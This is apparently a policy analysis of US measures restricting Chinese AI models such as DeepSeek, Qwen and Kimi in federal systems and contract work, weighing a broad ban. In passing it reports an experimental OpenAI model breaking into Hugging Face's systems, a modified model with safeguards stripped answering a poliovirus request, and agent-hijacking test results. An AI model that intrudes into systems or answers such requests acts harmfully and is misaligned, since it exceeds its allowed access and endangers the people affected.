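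The order also affects government contractors. If their contracts contain the relevant clause, they must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in the work. They must report any use they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The inquiry may be difficult for a contractor that doesn't keep a list of the models it uses.

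This is the only adopted measure that clearly applies to a free download. An agency's engineer may not install DeepSeek's weights on a government server, even if nobody buys anything and no data leaves the building. The measure works even though nobody controls the file, because the government controls the user. It also raises few First Amendment problems, since the government is choosing its own tools and private citizens can still use the model.

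The published reasons for the order apply more to DeepSeek's app than to its weights. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order cites servers in China, the personal data DeepSeek collects at sign-up, and the risk of prompts sending sensitive data abroad. None of this applies to a model running on an agency's own server. The order also says the models may contain malware or other weaknesses, but the research it cites is on DeepSeek's iPhone app. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the concerns could apply equally to American models. CAISI's hijacking results would have been better evidence against the weights, but the council doesn't publish its recommendations, so outsiders can't tell whether those results influenced the decision.

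The scope of the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is also unclear. It plainly covers a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek V4. It may also cover the version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, and perhaps an American model trained on that version's answers. A contractor in doubt should ask the agency before relying on such a model.

Agencies could ask CISA for an exception if, for example, they needed DeepSeek for a critical task. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that they had 60 days from the date of the order to ask, so the deadline passed in September, about four weeks before the public heard of the order. The secretary must review the order every year.

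The order extended to all civilian agencies a ban that many agencies had already imposed on their own. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek in January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from their devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Several states, including Texas and Virginia, did the same. Congress restricted DeepSeek in intelligence systems in December 2025, as BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies* reports. The DeepSeek order doesn't stop federal agencies from running Qwen or Kimi models, even though those models may have the same weaknesses.

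### What the House report would prohibit

The House committees' November report recommends closing this gap by prohibiting all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and in work on federal contracts. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to remove the models from sensitive functions, and nobody could use federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. The report did not establish that the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor's developer had led to a cyberattack or a data leak, as Yeni Şafak points out, so the case for these prohibitions rests on preventing future harm.

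The rule for contract work could affect far more companies than the rule for federal systems. Suppose a software company uses Cursor to write code for the Treasury. If Cursor's model derives from Moonshot's Kimi, the company might break the rule without knowing it. Congress would have to decide whether the ban covers derivatives and how much checking it expects of a small contractor.

None of the recommendations has become law. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The two Republicans who wrote the report will then lose their chairmanships, and bills that haven't passed will lapse. Members of both parties want stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill, which is the last realistic chance for many of these proposals in the current Congress.

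At the beginning of December 2026 the measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Status | Effect on a free download |
|---|---|---|
| ICTS prohibition of an AI model | The power exists; no known use against a model | Possible on paper, but doubtful in court |
| Entity List: Zhipu | Adopted in January 2025 | None |
| Entity List: DeepSeek | Approved by committee in 2025; held back as of June 2026 | None, even if adopted |
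| Remote-access rule for chips | Adopted in November 2026 as an interim final rule | None on existing models |
| DeepSeek orders for federal agencies | Adopted; civilian order dated July 2026 | Forbidden in federal systems and much contract work |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | Recommended by the House report | Forbidden there, if adopted |
| Removal from sensitive infrastructure functions | Recommended by the House report | Forbidden there, if adopted |
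| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Proposed in Congress | Uncertain |
| Treasury sanctions for distillation | Threatened in July 2026 | Uncertain |
| Duty to disclose the use of Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 | Still allowed |
| Broad ban on private use | Discussed in July 2026; not adopted | Forbidden, but very hard to enforce |

### The arguments over a broad ban

The administration considered tougher measures after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. ChinaTechNews, relaying an Axios report, describes a mix of regulatory pressure, purchasing rules and security warnings that would discourage companies without forbidding anything. Discussion of an outright ban has continued since.

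Supporters of a ban argue that it would affect fewer systems if it came early. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner compare Chinese models with drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police departments, farmers and power companies had come to rely on by the time the government restricted new drone models in December 2025. Supporters also argue that a ban would give American developers of open-weight models a larger market and protect companies that don't have the staff to test a model themselves.

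Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews have no force without a ban behind them. It defends reviewing open models, even though anyone can strip out their safeguards, on the grounds that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. This reasoning is fair for customers, most of whom will use the version that passed the review, but less convincing for attackers. The article describes a modified Chinese model that answered a request for help with making poliovirus, and an American ban would not remove that copy.

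The most obvious difficulty with a ban on Chinese models is enforcing it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloadable weights could make this nearly impossible. That is true for individuals, but large companies generally obey the law, and Microsoft and Hugging Face would too. A ban could therefore remove Chinese models from most commercial products while hardly affecting criminals or foreign governments.

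A ban would also take useful tools away from cybersecurity defenders. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated using a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, according to the Atlantic Council. American companies would lose their cheapest models, and Remler told CNBC that the administration may worry about harming start-ups. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed the July industry letter asking policymakers to preserve access to open-weight models. All of them have a commercial interest in the outcome; Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that run such models.

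Even some competitors of the Chinese developers oppose a complete ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers controls based on a model's capability and risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Chan and Remler both favour publishing findings about the risks and adopting purchasing rules that discourage government contractors from using Chinese models. This combination is easier to enforce and to defend in court than a ban, but it leaves private companies free to ignore the findings.

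The case for a ban is strongest where a failure could injure people or shut down a service, as in power grids and hospitals, and where the operator is easy to identify. The connected-vehicle rule shows that the department can write a ban covering a whole class of products. For other operators, the evidence so far supports warnings and conditions on hosts more than a ban.

A narrower rule still has to define which models it covers. A rule based on Chinese origin, such as the one in the House report, would not require test results. It would apply equally to a well-tested GLM model and an unknown one, but would not cover an American model that is just as easy to hijack. A rule based on measured risk would be fairer and easier to defend in court, but CAISI would have to test far more models than it does now, including American ones.
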